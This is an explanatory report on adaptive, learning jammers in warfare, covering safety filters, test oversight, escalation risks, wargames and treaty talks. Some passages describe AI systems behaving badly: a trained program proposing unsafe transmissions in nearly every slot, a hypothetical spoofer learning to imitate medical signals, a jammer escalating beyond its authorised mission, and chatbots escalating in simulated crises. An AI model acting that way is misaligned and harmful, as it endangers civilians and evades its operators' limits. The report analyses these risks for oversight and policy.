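The filter corrected between 900 and 1,000 proposals in each run of 1,000 slots, and no unsafe group transmitted. It probably reduced the number of delivered messages by less than the results show. Without the filter, the system was counted as delivering as many messages as the channels could carry, even though the program's proposals nearly always contained a conflict, so the count seems to include messages that interference would have ruined.

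The number of corrections is more worrying, because even after training the program was still proposing something unsafe in almost every slot. If the filter had failed, very little else would have prevented interference. Testers should therefore record how often a filter intervenes and treat a sharp rise as a reason to stop and retest, even if the system has transmitted nothing forbidden.

The simulated filter also had an accurate map of which devices conflict, which a jammer would not have for the radios around it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a way to build a shield from earlier data when nobody knows exactly how the surroundings will respond. The shield allows for a range of possible responses and blocks policies that could be unsafe under any of them. The safety guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty, and depends on data from the environment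 where the shield is used. If an enemy behaves differently from what the data shows, the guarantee might no longer apply.

A filter that only compares frequencies with a list does not need to predict anyone's behaviour, but it therefore cannot detect harm on a permitted frequency. The list may be out of date, as in the invented mission where a medical unit had changed frequency. A radio that is only listening may give off no signal the jammer can detect, so neither the learner nor the filter would have any sign that somebody depends on it. Transmitters also leak some energy into neighbouring frequencies, and a filter that checks only the command might pass a signal that spills into a forbidden one, so testers need to measure what leaves the antenna.

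Designers can allow for leakage by adding a margin around each forbidden frequency. Harm to an unknown listener is harder to prevent, and time limits and quick reports of interference can only reduce it.

### A smaller test office

This testing needs staff, and the Pentagon's central test office has fewer than it did in early 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a memo dated 27 May, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025). The memo also ended the office's authority to hire the contractors who had filled gaps in its expertise, according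 to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from POGO, which campaigns on government oversight.

Part of the cut has since been reversed. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, gives figures for authorised civilian posts that total 89 in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The air warfare team went from 14 posts to 4 and then to 6.

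The number of programmes the office oversees also fell by about a third, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Several factors contributed, according to GAO, so the staff cuts may not explain all of the fall. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren, the programmes that lost this oversight of their operational testing include the Army's new long-range assault aircraft, one of the service's highest priorities.

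A jammer that is not on the list must still meet the directive's testing rules, but the service that wants it will do more of the checking itself. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions without necessarily affecting safety. A second opinion may be especially valuable for a learning jammer, because the service has an interest in finding that an update does not count as a new operating state.

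The White House ordered an update to the directive, and the new text may also change the testing rules. Senator Gallego asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if the update shortened testing.

GAO raised three other issues relevant to jammers. Congress may need to explicitly require oversight of classified programmes and of programmes that use a faster purchasing route. The office may need more secure workspace for classified work. The Pentagon may also need to keep its own store of digital test data, because a contractor now manages that data. To tell whether an updated jammer behaves differently, testers need records of how earlier versions behaved in the same tests.

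## Could adaptive jamming start or widen a war?

Testers can measure how a jammer behaves against the opponents they have built, but not how a foreign government will interpret its jamming. A wrong interpretation could lead to inadvertent escalation, which *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) defines as escalation that results from military operations or threats that nobody intended to be escalatory.

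No learning jammer is publicly known to have started or widened a war, so the risk has to be judged from ordinary jamming and how learning would change it. A government might mistake jamming for the start of an attack, lose a sensor that its nuclear forces rely on, see its civilians harmed, or blame the wrong state. Two automatic systems might also respond to each other with increasingly strong action.

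### When jamming looks like the start of an attack

On 23 May 1967, three American radar sites in the far north, built to detect Soviet missiles, seemed to be jammed. The United States considered jamming these stations an act of war, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (CU Boulder, 2016). At least a few bomber crews ran to their planes, EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reports. The cause was a solar flare. When the command post asked about activity on the sun, the military's solar forecasters could offer this harmless explanation. The danger came entirely from interpreting the interference as jamming.

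A country whose signals are jammed can reasonably suspect an attack, because jamming often opens one, as it did in the American operation to seize Nicolás Maduro. But much jamming leads to nothing worse. South Korea has repeatedly accused North Korea of jamming satellite navigation near their border since 2010, and the two have not gone to war over it.

Jamming is therefore more alarming in a crisis than on a quiet day. In an invented example, a border radar is jammed on 90 per cent of the days when an attack begins and on 1 per cent of other days. If the estimated chance of an attack on a quiet day is one in 10,000, jamming raises it to just under 1 per cent. If a crisis has already raised the estimate to one in 20, the same jamming raises it to 83 per cent.

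A learning jammer could make the estimate worse by producing an unfamiliar signal. If officers have seen signals like it on only 0.1 per cent of ordinary days, their estimate in the same crisis rises to 98 per cent. They might conclude that the enemy had saved the signal for a war, when the jammer had tried a new option on a routine patrol. If such signals became common, officers would learn to discount them, but might then discount a real attack.

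### Sensors that also serve nuclear forces

A misreading is most dangerous when the affected equipment also serves nuclear forces. James Acton, co-director of the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, examines such equipment in *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and-Control Capabilities* (2018). He calls nuclear warning or command equipment entangled if it also supports conventional operations, if non-nuclear weapons can threaten it, or both. For example, American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attack and also alert defences against conventional missiles. China's air-defence radars help protect both its nuclear and conventional forces.

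A state might attack such equipment only to win a conventional battle. Acton describes three ways this could still lead to nuclear threats, or even nuclear use:

- The victim might think that the attacker is preparing a nuclear strike and wants to blind it first. Acton calls this misinterpreted warning.
- The United States plans to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war, partly by finding and intercepting enemy missiles. If its sensors began to fail, it might fear that it would soon lose the chance.
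- China or Russia might fear losing its nuclear weapons and disperse its mobile missiles to protect them. The United States might then see the dispersal as aggressive.

Acton thinks threats or deeper conventional strikes are more likely responses than nuclear use. But in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon threatened to consider using nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on American warning and command systems. In *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, Acton (2018) called such a response disproportionate because an attack on satellites would probably kill nobody. The Russian analysts Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov warn in *Entanglement* that even a local conventional conflict could rapidly become a global nuclear war. They say experts in Russia and elsewhere underestimate the danger by assuming that any escalation would be deliberate.

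Acton mostly discusses cyberweapons, anti-satellite weapons and precision missiles, some of which do permanent damage. Jamming is usually temporary, so the victim may discover its mistake once the jamming ends. But misinterpreted warning depends on what the victim believes while its sensor is jammed, and a few minutes may be long enough for it to make a harmful decision.

Missile-warning systems already allow for some errors. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines American missile-warning procedures from 2011, which may since have changed. The procedures list interference, the aurora and solar glare as background noise that can resemble a launch, and state that false reports "can never be eliminated". They require near-certainty and a comparison of different kinds of sensor for a nuclear attack on North America, but allow more false reports of shorter-range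 missiles in a war zone so that warnings arrive faster. Jammers are most likely to operate in war zones, so their interference would often affect the part of the system that allows more false alarms.

Specialists who write a jamming response for a library have time to ask what else the target radar does. A learning jammer could find an unstudied way to jam an air-defence radar, and its receiver could not detect that a nuclear command post relied on the same radar.

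The restricted frequency list would not necessarily prevent this, because none of its three categories is meant to protect an enemy's nuclear warning system. Commanders could add a fourth category, or forbid jamming near certain sites. But they would first have to know which radars serve nuclear forces, and Acton notes that less is known about the Chinese and Russian systems than about the American one.

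States can also make their warning systems harder to disable. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, suggests placing 20 or 30 small sensors on satellites built for other purposes. Each would be less capable than a dedicated satellite, but losing one would be much less alarming. Acton considers it even simpler to teach officers that an enemy may attack shared equipment for purely conventional reasons.

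### Neutral countries and wrong suspects

Jamming can also harm countries that neither side meant to involve. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that much electronic warfare is difficult or impossible to aim only at military objects, and that it endangers people by causing navigation and aircraft identification to fail.

In December 2024 an Azerbaijan Airlines flight bound for Grozny, in Russia, crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. Azerbaijan's president said that electronic warfare had affected the aircraft before ground fire hit it. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian air-defence missiles had exploded near it. Relations between Azerbaijan and Russia suffered, but the two countries did not fight. The jamming is not known to have involved a learning system.

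This is some evidence that a government can treat even a deadly incident as a diplomatic dispute. But Azerbaijan had strong reasons not to fight a much larger neighbour, and a state with powerful allies might have responded differently.

Learning could make such incidents more common if a jammer widens its signal or selects a civilian radar by mistake. It could also make the resulting disputes harder to settle. If people programmed the jammer's response, their government can find out who approved it and promise to remove it. If the jammer learned the response, the government may first need to reconstruct how that happened, and the other side could think it is lying when it truthfully says it doesn't know yet.

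A state might also blame the wrong country. Acton worries that a state in a confrontation might blame its opponent for a third party's cyber operation. Jamming is easier to trace because a jammer has to transmit, so several receivers can work out its position. But its position doesn't always identify its owner. For example, a drone over international waters could belong to any of several countries.

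Analysts can use familiar signal patterns as a further clue to who is jamming, but a learning jammer may abandon them. Two countries' jammers could even learn the same signal if both practised against the same radar. Blaming the wrong country for jamming is probably less likely to lead to war than losing a nuclear warning sensor, because governments usually have other evidence about who is operating nearby. The risk is greater if they have only minutes to use that evidence.

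### The comparison with a stock-market crash

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, warned in Foreign Policy (2018) of a "flash war", by analogy with stock-market flash crashes. He explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that automated forces might react to each other so quickly that people would struggle to control the escalation. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), trading programs reacting to each other caused the flash crash of 2010, in which the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 per cent within minutes and recovered in less than an hour.

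Two jammers could form a similar loop. Suppose jammer A transmits at 1 watt. Jammer B answers at 1.5 times A's power, A answers at 1.5 times B's, and so on, up to a limit of 1,000 watts. After n responses the power would be 1.5ⁿ watts, so the 18th response reaches the limit. At 100 responses a second, that takes less than a fifth of a second.

The jamming stops growing once both jammers reach full power. It can cause widespread interference, but it cannot lead to war unless something connects it to weapons. An automatic rule might fire a missile at any strong transmitter, or an officer might see the surge and conclude that a battle had begun. The second possibility fits the argument of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, which predicts that governments will keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands but warns that machine speed and miscalculation could make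 people more likely to go to war.

An engineer can read the figure of 1.5 in a written rule and predict the surge. If the jammers learn, the strength of each response may change during the exchange. The jammers might also circle, as the learners in the two-channel game did, without their responses becoming stronger. Learning therefore makes the outcome harder to predict, but not always worse.

Stock exchanges responded to such crashes with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre points out that nobody can call a timeout in war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law nevertheless considers circuit breakers a promising model for military AI. An exchange can stop every trader because all their orders pass through it, and most traders want the market to survive. No institution can stop both sides in a war this way, and each side may suspect that the other will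 use a pause to gain an advantage.

However, one side can limit this kind of loop by itself. Suppose A has a breaker that caps its power at ten times the starting level and alerts an officer. The breaker trips at the sixth response, which would otherwise have reached 11.4 watts. B then raises its power once more, to 15 watts, and stays there because A's power has stopped rising. A is now the weaker jammer, which its commander might not accept if an aircraft needed protection.

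Jamming is also only one part of a confrontation. Scharre notes that a commander can tell people to defend themselves without starting a war and expect them to work out what that means in an unclear situation. An automatic breaker can cap a transmitter's power, but it can't make that judgment about the two forces' other actions.

### What the wargames found

A wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, is probably the best-known attempt to study these problems. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the game, which was set in a future where China was the dominant power in East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says the team wanted to know whether making decisions at machine speed could lead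 to escalation at the same speed.

An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, describes the moves in the game. The American side first used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its AI decision system, but the attack had limited effect because the ship relied so little on the system. Japan and the United States then held naval exercises with their missile defences on full autonomy, and China only watched. Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not understand the purpose, and the blockade failed.

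China then turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, which withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

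RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Wong adds that the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage, and that the first deaths changed the course of the game. Judging by the account of the moves, though, speed was only part of the problem. The American players could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant, and the Chinese side may have thought it safe to destroy uncrewed vehicles. The Japanese and American players themselves decided to sink the submarine.

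RAND also found that escalation was most likely when machines made most of the decisions and people were physically at risk. A learning jammer that chooses its own targets among crewed aircraft would fit that description. Escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and mostly machines were at risk, but in this game China kept the initiative.

The game is indirect evidence about jammers, because the account of it includes no jamming. It was also a single game, and other players might have chosen differently. RAND's *Integrating Intermediate Force Capabilities into Wargames* reports that designers try to include electromagnetic warfare but usually have difficulty doing so.

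Keating took part in a newer game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in autumn 2025, in which players advised China's president on whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of ships near Taiwan. The players knew that the system was 95 per cent accurate in tests, but every group took a more cautious approach and required a human order before it could fire. A few days later in the story, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing several people. The organisers had scripted the malfunction, so the game can't be used to estimate how likely one is. It suggests that leaders may face a crisis over a system's mistake even if they never authorised the system to fire.

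A set of games in early 2023 gave less reason for concern. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations run as a randomised trial, in which the rival's level of AI varied. That variation had no observable effect on the players' strategy. A randomised trial isolates one cause better than a single game does, but this one tested how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's AI, not how two fast systems interact, so it can't rule out the kind of escalation that RAND reported.

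Researchers have also let chatbots play such games. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which all five models escalated, even when peaceful options were available. These results are more relevant to software that advises commanders than to jammers, because a jammer's learned policy chooses signals and does not decide whether to go to war.

### The case that jamming prevents violence

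Jamming can also reduce the violence in a conflict. It kills nobody directly, its effects are often reversible, and it gives a commander an alternative to a missile. In a public wargame described by Warrior Maven, players considered jamming Chinese communications instead of using direct fire. Destroying a radar may kill its crew, and their government may feel it has to retaliate. If the radar is only jammed, both governments can treat the incident as minor once the radar is working again.

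Experience with cyberattacks offers some evidence that jamming may not escalate a conflict. The Cato Institute judged in 2019 that cyber operations had not led to escalation up to then, but warned that more aggressive American policies could change this. The comparison is imperfect, because governments can often keep quiet about a cyberattack, while jamming may affect thousands of phones or aircraft at once.

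The argument is strongest when jamming replaces a strike, but in many cases jamming makes a strike easier. In Venezuela it helped American forces carry out a raid, and in Ukraine both sides use it as part of a full-scale war. It is unclear whether jamming reduced deaths in either case, because the public record cannot establish what the forces would have done without it. Commanders may also use jamming more freely because it seems harmless. In RAND's game, destroying uncrewed machines seemed a low-risk choice until it led to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

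Learning could make jamming more restrained if designers rewarded restraint. A jammer might learn to use the weakest and narrowest signal that protects an aircraft, much as Sagduyu and colleagues' transmitter learned to keep its power low. Such a signal would affect fewer bystanders than jamming at full power.

### Eight minutes in an invented crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, East and West, are holding rival exercises along a disputed coast. West flies a drone carrying a jammer that learns. East has a coastal air-defence radar and, nearby, a radar that warns its nuclear forces of incoming missiles.

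| Time | Event | What each side can observe | Possible wrong conclusion | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The jammer tries a wider signal | East's coastal radar loses its picture; West's display shows success | East: an air raid has begun | A ban on new signals near the coast |
| 02:01 | The coastal radar automatically switches to a wartime mode | West detects a signal that is not in its library | West: East is about to fire | An officer's approval before the jammer responds to an unknown mode |
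| 02:02 | The jammer adapts and also disrupts the warning radar | East has lost two radars; West knows of only one | East: West is preparing a nuclear strike | A check with East's satellites, which show no launch |
| 02:05 | East disperses its mobile missiles | West's satellites detect the movement | West: East is preparing to use them | A message that the move is defensive |
| 02:08 | West switches the jammer off | East's radars recover | East: the pause is a trick | An earlier message giving the exact time |

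The satellite check at 02:02 doesn't require East to trust West. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, made a similar check in September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. Scharre recounts that Petrov doubted the new system, thought five missiles made no sense as a first strike, and called the ground radars, which had detected nothing. He told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. East's officer would need enough time and a working sensor of a different kind to make such a check.

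West could also send a message that East can check. If West announces at 02:06 that its jammer will go silent at exactly 02:08, and East's radars recover at that moment, East has evidence that West controls the jammer and is willing to stop. West might still have other plans, but stopping would be hard to reconcile with an attempt to keep East blind.

West can send that message only if it knows that its drone is causing the problem. The drone's display shows one successful action against one radar, and nobody in West can see that the warning radar is out. East could complain, but it may not want to reveal that it can no longer detect missiles. The American research institute CNAS (2021) proposes that states agree on standards for sharing information and notifying each other about AI-enabled systems. One useful standard would let either side ask the other to stop all jamming in an area for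 a few minutes, without saying which of its sensors had failed.

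## Which international rules cover military use of the spectrum, and what is being negotiated?

The United States and Russia have a 1989 agreement that lets each side's forces ask the other's to stop interfering with their communications, but it applies only in peacetime. Like most international law that affects jammers, it predates jammers that learn. The other rules come from radio treaties, the law of armed conflict and a few agreements about particular signals. States are also discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), but in November 2026 they stopped short of opening treaty negotiations.

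### The radio treaties

Nearly every state belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio and telecommunications. Article 45 of its constitution forbids any station, whatever its purpose, from causing harmful interference to other members' radio services. Under the ITU's Radio Regulations, interference is harmful if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts an ordinary radio service. The threshold is lower for safety services, such as aircraft navigation, where interference only has to endanger the service.

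Article 45 would outlaw most jamming that crosses a border if Article 48 did not leave members "their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". Article 48 still requires these installations to follow, so far as possible, the rules on distress calls and on preventing harmful interference.

The freedom can reasonably be read as covering the interference a military intends, and the duty to avoid interference where possible as covering the rest, such as the effect on a neighbour's airliners. A state that could have fitted a filter to keep a learning jammer off distress frequencies, but chose not to, would then struggle to show that it had done what was possible. A government could argue that avoiding interference is never possible for a jammer, since a jammer exists to interfere, but that reading is less reasonable.

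The ITU cannot enforce either article. In 2024 its Radio Regulations Board concluded that interference with several European countries' satellites appeared to come from ground stations in Russia, and asked Russia to stop. The board cannot fine a state or switch off a transmitter, and European governments were still complaining about Russian interference in 2025. In October 2025 the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which also cannot force a state to stop, condemned Russia and North Korea for interfering with satellite navigation.

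### What interference does to airliners and ships

The European Union's aviation safety agency and the airlines' association IATA reported in June 2025 that cases of aircraft losing satellite navigation had risen by 220 per cent between 2021 and 2024. Governments around the Baltic told ICAO that interference had affected nearly 123,000 flights in their region in the first four months of 2025.

These figures measure disruption, not injury. An "affected" flight may have lost its signal for a minute or an hour, and airliners have other ways to navigate. But crews have more to do, and controllers may have to guide aircraft that would normally navigate on their own.

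Interference affected nearly 1,000 ships a day around the Gulf in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran. On 17 June two tankers, the *Front Eagle* and the *Adalynn*, collided near the Strait of Hormuz, and rescuers evacuated the *Adalynn*'s crew. The *Front Eagle* had broadcast false positions two days earlier, including one on land. The United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement, though interference may have contributed.

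These figures show that civilians are already exposed to jamming that people chose and programmed, though they don't distinguish learning jammers from ordinary ones. A jammer that chooses its own frequencies could extend the harm to services nobody had considered.

### When does jamming count as an attack?

The strictest rules in the law of armed conflict apply to attacks, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Before an attack, commanders must check that the target is a military objective, take precautions to spare civilians, and call the attack off if the expected civilian harm is excessive.

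Lawyers usually judge whether an operation is an attack by its consequences. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how the law applies to cyber operations, counts an operation as an attack if it could reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. By that test, blanking a radar screen for ten minutes is not an attack, but jamming a drone so that it falls on a crowded street may well be one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, takes the broader view that disabling an object can be an attack even if nothing breaks. Jamming is hard to classify under this view too, because the object works again once the jamming stops.

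A learning jammer can move from one category to the other during a mission. Suppose an officer authorises it to break the control links of enemy drones, which normally respond by flying home. After ten minutes the jammer finds a signal that also disrupts their navigation, and the drones start crashing into the town below. The mission has arguably become an attack, but nobody has weighed the risk to the town. If the crashes were foreseeable when the officer authorised the mission, the officer should have treated it as an attack from the start.

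Some duties apply even without an attack. Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Medical units have special protection, so cutting off an ambulance service's radio could be unlawful even if the jamming hurt nobody directly.

Spoofing can also break the protocol's rule against misusing the recognised signals that identify medical units and aircraft, although the law permits ruses such as decoys and false information. A spoofing system rewarded for avoiding fire might learn that imitating a medical aircraft works best. Its designers would need to exclude these signals from its options, because an enemy deceived by a false medical signal may later fire on a real medical aircraft.

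### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. "Means" is broad enough to include many jammers that a government might not call weapons. But the article does not define when a modified weapon counts as new, and this omission matters most for systems that change themselves.

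Treating every update to a learning jammer as a new jammer would require lawyers to review thousands of versions a minute, but never doing so could let one review cover behaviour that no lawyer had considered. A workable approach is to review the limits on learning. Lawyers would ask whether any behaviour the limits allow would be unlawful, and would repeat the review if the limits changed. This is feasible if the jammer may only choose among ten known signals, but much less so if it can build its own.

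GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts working under the CCW, called for a review of any modification with a significant impact on how a system identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. The draft did not exclude changes that a system makes to itself. According to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France told a meeting in September 2026 that legal reviews of modified systems were missing from the group's final report. The United States said there that the group had needed more time to agree when and how to review modifications.

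The duty to review weapons varies by country. The United States and Türkiye are not parties to Additional Protocol I, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. On the expert group's last day, Türkiye said that each state would carry out reviews according to its own obligations, a United Nations transcript shows.

### Older agreements about signals

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated rules for particular kinds of interference that could start a war by accident. Several of these rules survive, and Russia has taken over the Soviet obligations.

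| Agreement | Rule on signals | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accident Measures Agreement (1971) | Tell the other side at once about signs of interference with missile-warning systems, if this could create a risk of nuclear war | No end date and no known withdrawal |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974) | Do not interfere with the means of verifying its limit on underground nuclear tests | Renews every five years unless one side gives notice, and no notice is publicly known |
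| Dangerous Military Activities Agreement (1989) | Do not interfere with command networks in a way that could harm the other side's personnel or equipment | No known withdrawal |
| New START (2010) | Do not interfere with satellites and other national means of verification | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (2014) | Avoid aiming fire-control radar at ships or aircraft | Voluntary from the start, and still the agreed code |

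The 1971 agreement requires a side that detects signs of interference with its warning systems, or with the communications that serve them, to notify the other, but it does not ban the interference. This rule is well suited to learning jammers because the victim can give notice without knowing whether an officer, a software fault or a learned policy was responsible. However, the agreement binds only two countries, so it would not help if a Chinese or Indian sensor failed.

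The first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences, signed in 1972, banned interference with the satellites used to verify them. Later arms treaties repeated the ban, and New START was the last to apply it to long-range nuclear forces. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe has a similar clause, but it no longer binds Russia, which withdrew in 2023. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty's clause remains in force, but it protects only the means of checking that treaty's limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. A state that jammed a satellite used to count missiles would no longer violate New START, although it might violate the ITU's rules.

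The 1989 agreement comes closest to regulating an ordinary jammer. Its definition of interference covers actions that hamper, interrupt or limit the systems used to control forces. If troops detect interference that could harm them and believe that nearby forces of the other side are causing it, they may tell those forces. If those forces find that their own activities are the cause, they must act quickly to end the interference.

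This duty does not depend on intent, so a government could not excuse itself by explaining that its jammer had learned the signal. But the government needs to be able to find the jammer responsible. If its drones change frequency without keeping a log, it may be unable to tell whether a complaint is correct.

Software makes the naval code's rule on fire-control radar harder to apply. This type of radar follows a target closely enough to guide a weapon, and a crew can often recognise it by its steady, concentrated signal. In December 2025 Japan accused Chinese carrier-based fighters of directing radar at its aircraft near Okinawa, while China described the use of search radar in flight training as normal. Both governments agreed that the radars had been on but disagreed about what this meant. Such disputes would be harder to settle if a cognitive radar moved between searching and tracking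 using signals nobody had recorded. The code does not list jamming among the actions that commanders should avoid.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts spent 2024 to 2026 working out elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

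The group's last session ended in September 2026 with a late dispute over the wording. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated 3 September, a day before the session was due to close. On the final day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that opposition from the US and Russia had put an agreement in doubt. Delegates worked until early on 5 September, but the report is officially dated 4 September because the meeting stopped the clock.

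The agreement required concessions. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) notes that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. Xinhua, China's state news agency, relayed a more detailed Washington Post investigation in 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reportedly weakened safety clauses in UN talks on controlling AI weapons"). According to the investigation, the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The deletions included a requirement for people to review military targets identified by an AI system. Xinhua has an interest in a story that embarrasses Washington, but *U.S. and Russia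 remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), from Ukraine's NV, relays the same investigation, and Austria also complained of late changes by a few delegations.

The Seventh Review Conference then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do with the result. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

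A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened over the last two days of the conference. The protocol became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by 3:30. The conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

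Jurist reports that the expert group will do this work in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". Løvold, whose organisation campaigns for stronger rules, believes either power can veto the process.

The change of verb probably matters less than Løvold suggests, because Russia and the United States would have had the same veto under a mandate to negotiate by consensus. The loss of an agreed goal matters more, because states could spend two years on a text and then disagree about whether it was meant to be binding.

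### Who wants what?

Russia argues that existing law covers these weapons. It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, that such weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them.

The United States also prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, but it proposed more work, asking for a mandate lasting several years, smaller groups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. These exchanges could be useful for jammers if governments explained how they decide that a learned update needs a new review, but they could remain too general to help because militaries keep their jamming methods secret.

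Treaty supporters want binding prohibitions and limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led them at the Review Conference. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW. In November, the campaign Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, but Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, a looser standard than the campaign's title suggests.

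Other governments fall between these positions. China welcomed the expert group's report and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone. India wanted more discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. France was willing to negotiate but would accept less.

Supporters could pursue a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could be stronger because no opponent could veto it. But Russia and the United States would probably stay out, and they own many of the jammers that a rule on learning would have to cover.

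### Do the draft's words leave jammers out?

The 2025 draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons that work together with other technology and can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those steps. Before the final report was adopted, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded how delegations had understood the revised version. His explanation and the 2025 wording make it reasonably clear whether some jammers fit the description, but leave others in doubt.

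The word **"lethal"** excludes few systems. Under the 2025 draft, a system could still qualify if its use killed no one, for instance if it damaged objects or injured people. The chair added that what matters is what a system can do, not its purpose or primary function. A government therefore could not exclude a jammer just because it was not built to kill.

The word "weapon" is a more serious obstacle because the draft does not define it. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers offers a partial precedent. It bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, so the convention can treat a beam of electromagnetic energy as a weapon. But it does not cover blindness as a side effect of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. States restricted injury to people but did not restrict attacks on sensors, and a government would draw roughly the same distinction to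 exclude jammers.

"Engage" is also undefined. If it means to attack in the legal sense, a jammer would qualify only when its signal could be expected to cause physical harm. If it means to act against a target, nearly every jammer that chooses its own targets would qualify.

A jammer that automatically guides a missile to a radar fits the characterisation, because the combined system includes the missile, which is clearly a weapon. Most governments today would probably read the characterisation as leaving out a jammer that only blanks radar screens. A jammer that brings down aircraft is a less clear case, and its operators could not safely assume that it is exempt. The 2025 draft also let states exclude certain types of system later, so they could settle the question by stating whether electronic warfare systems are excluded.

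The chair's explanation closely resembles the Pentagon's directive on who selects the target, in that a type of target is not a "specific group". A jammer set to suppress any radar of a certain type would therefore count as autonomous under the chair's explanation too, if it counts as a weapon at all.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair restored "identify" alongside "select and engage", which adds a new complication. Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* points out that people do some of the identifying before launch, by building the profile that a system matches against and setting how close a match must be. With a threat library, the division of work between people and the system stays fixed during the mission. But a jammer that adjusts its own profiles takes over some of the identifying that people did, and nobody may notice because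 the operator's instructions haven't changed.

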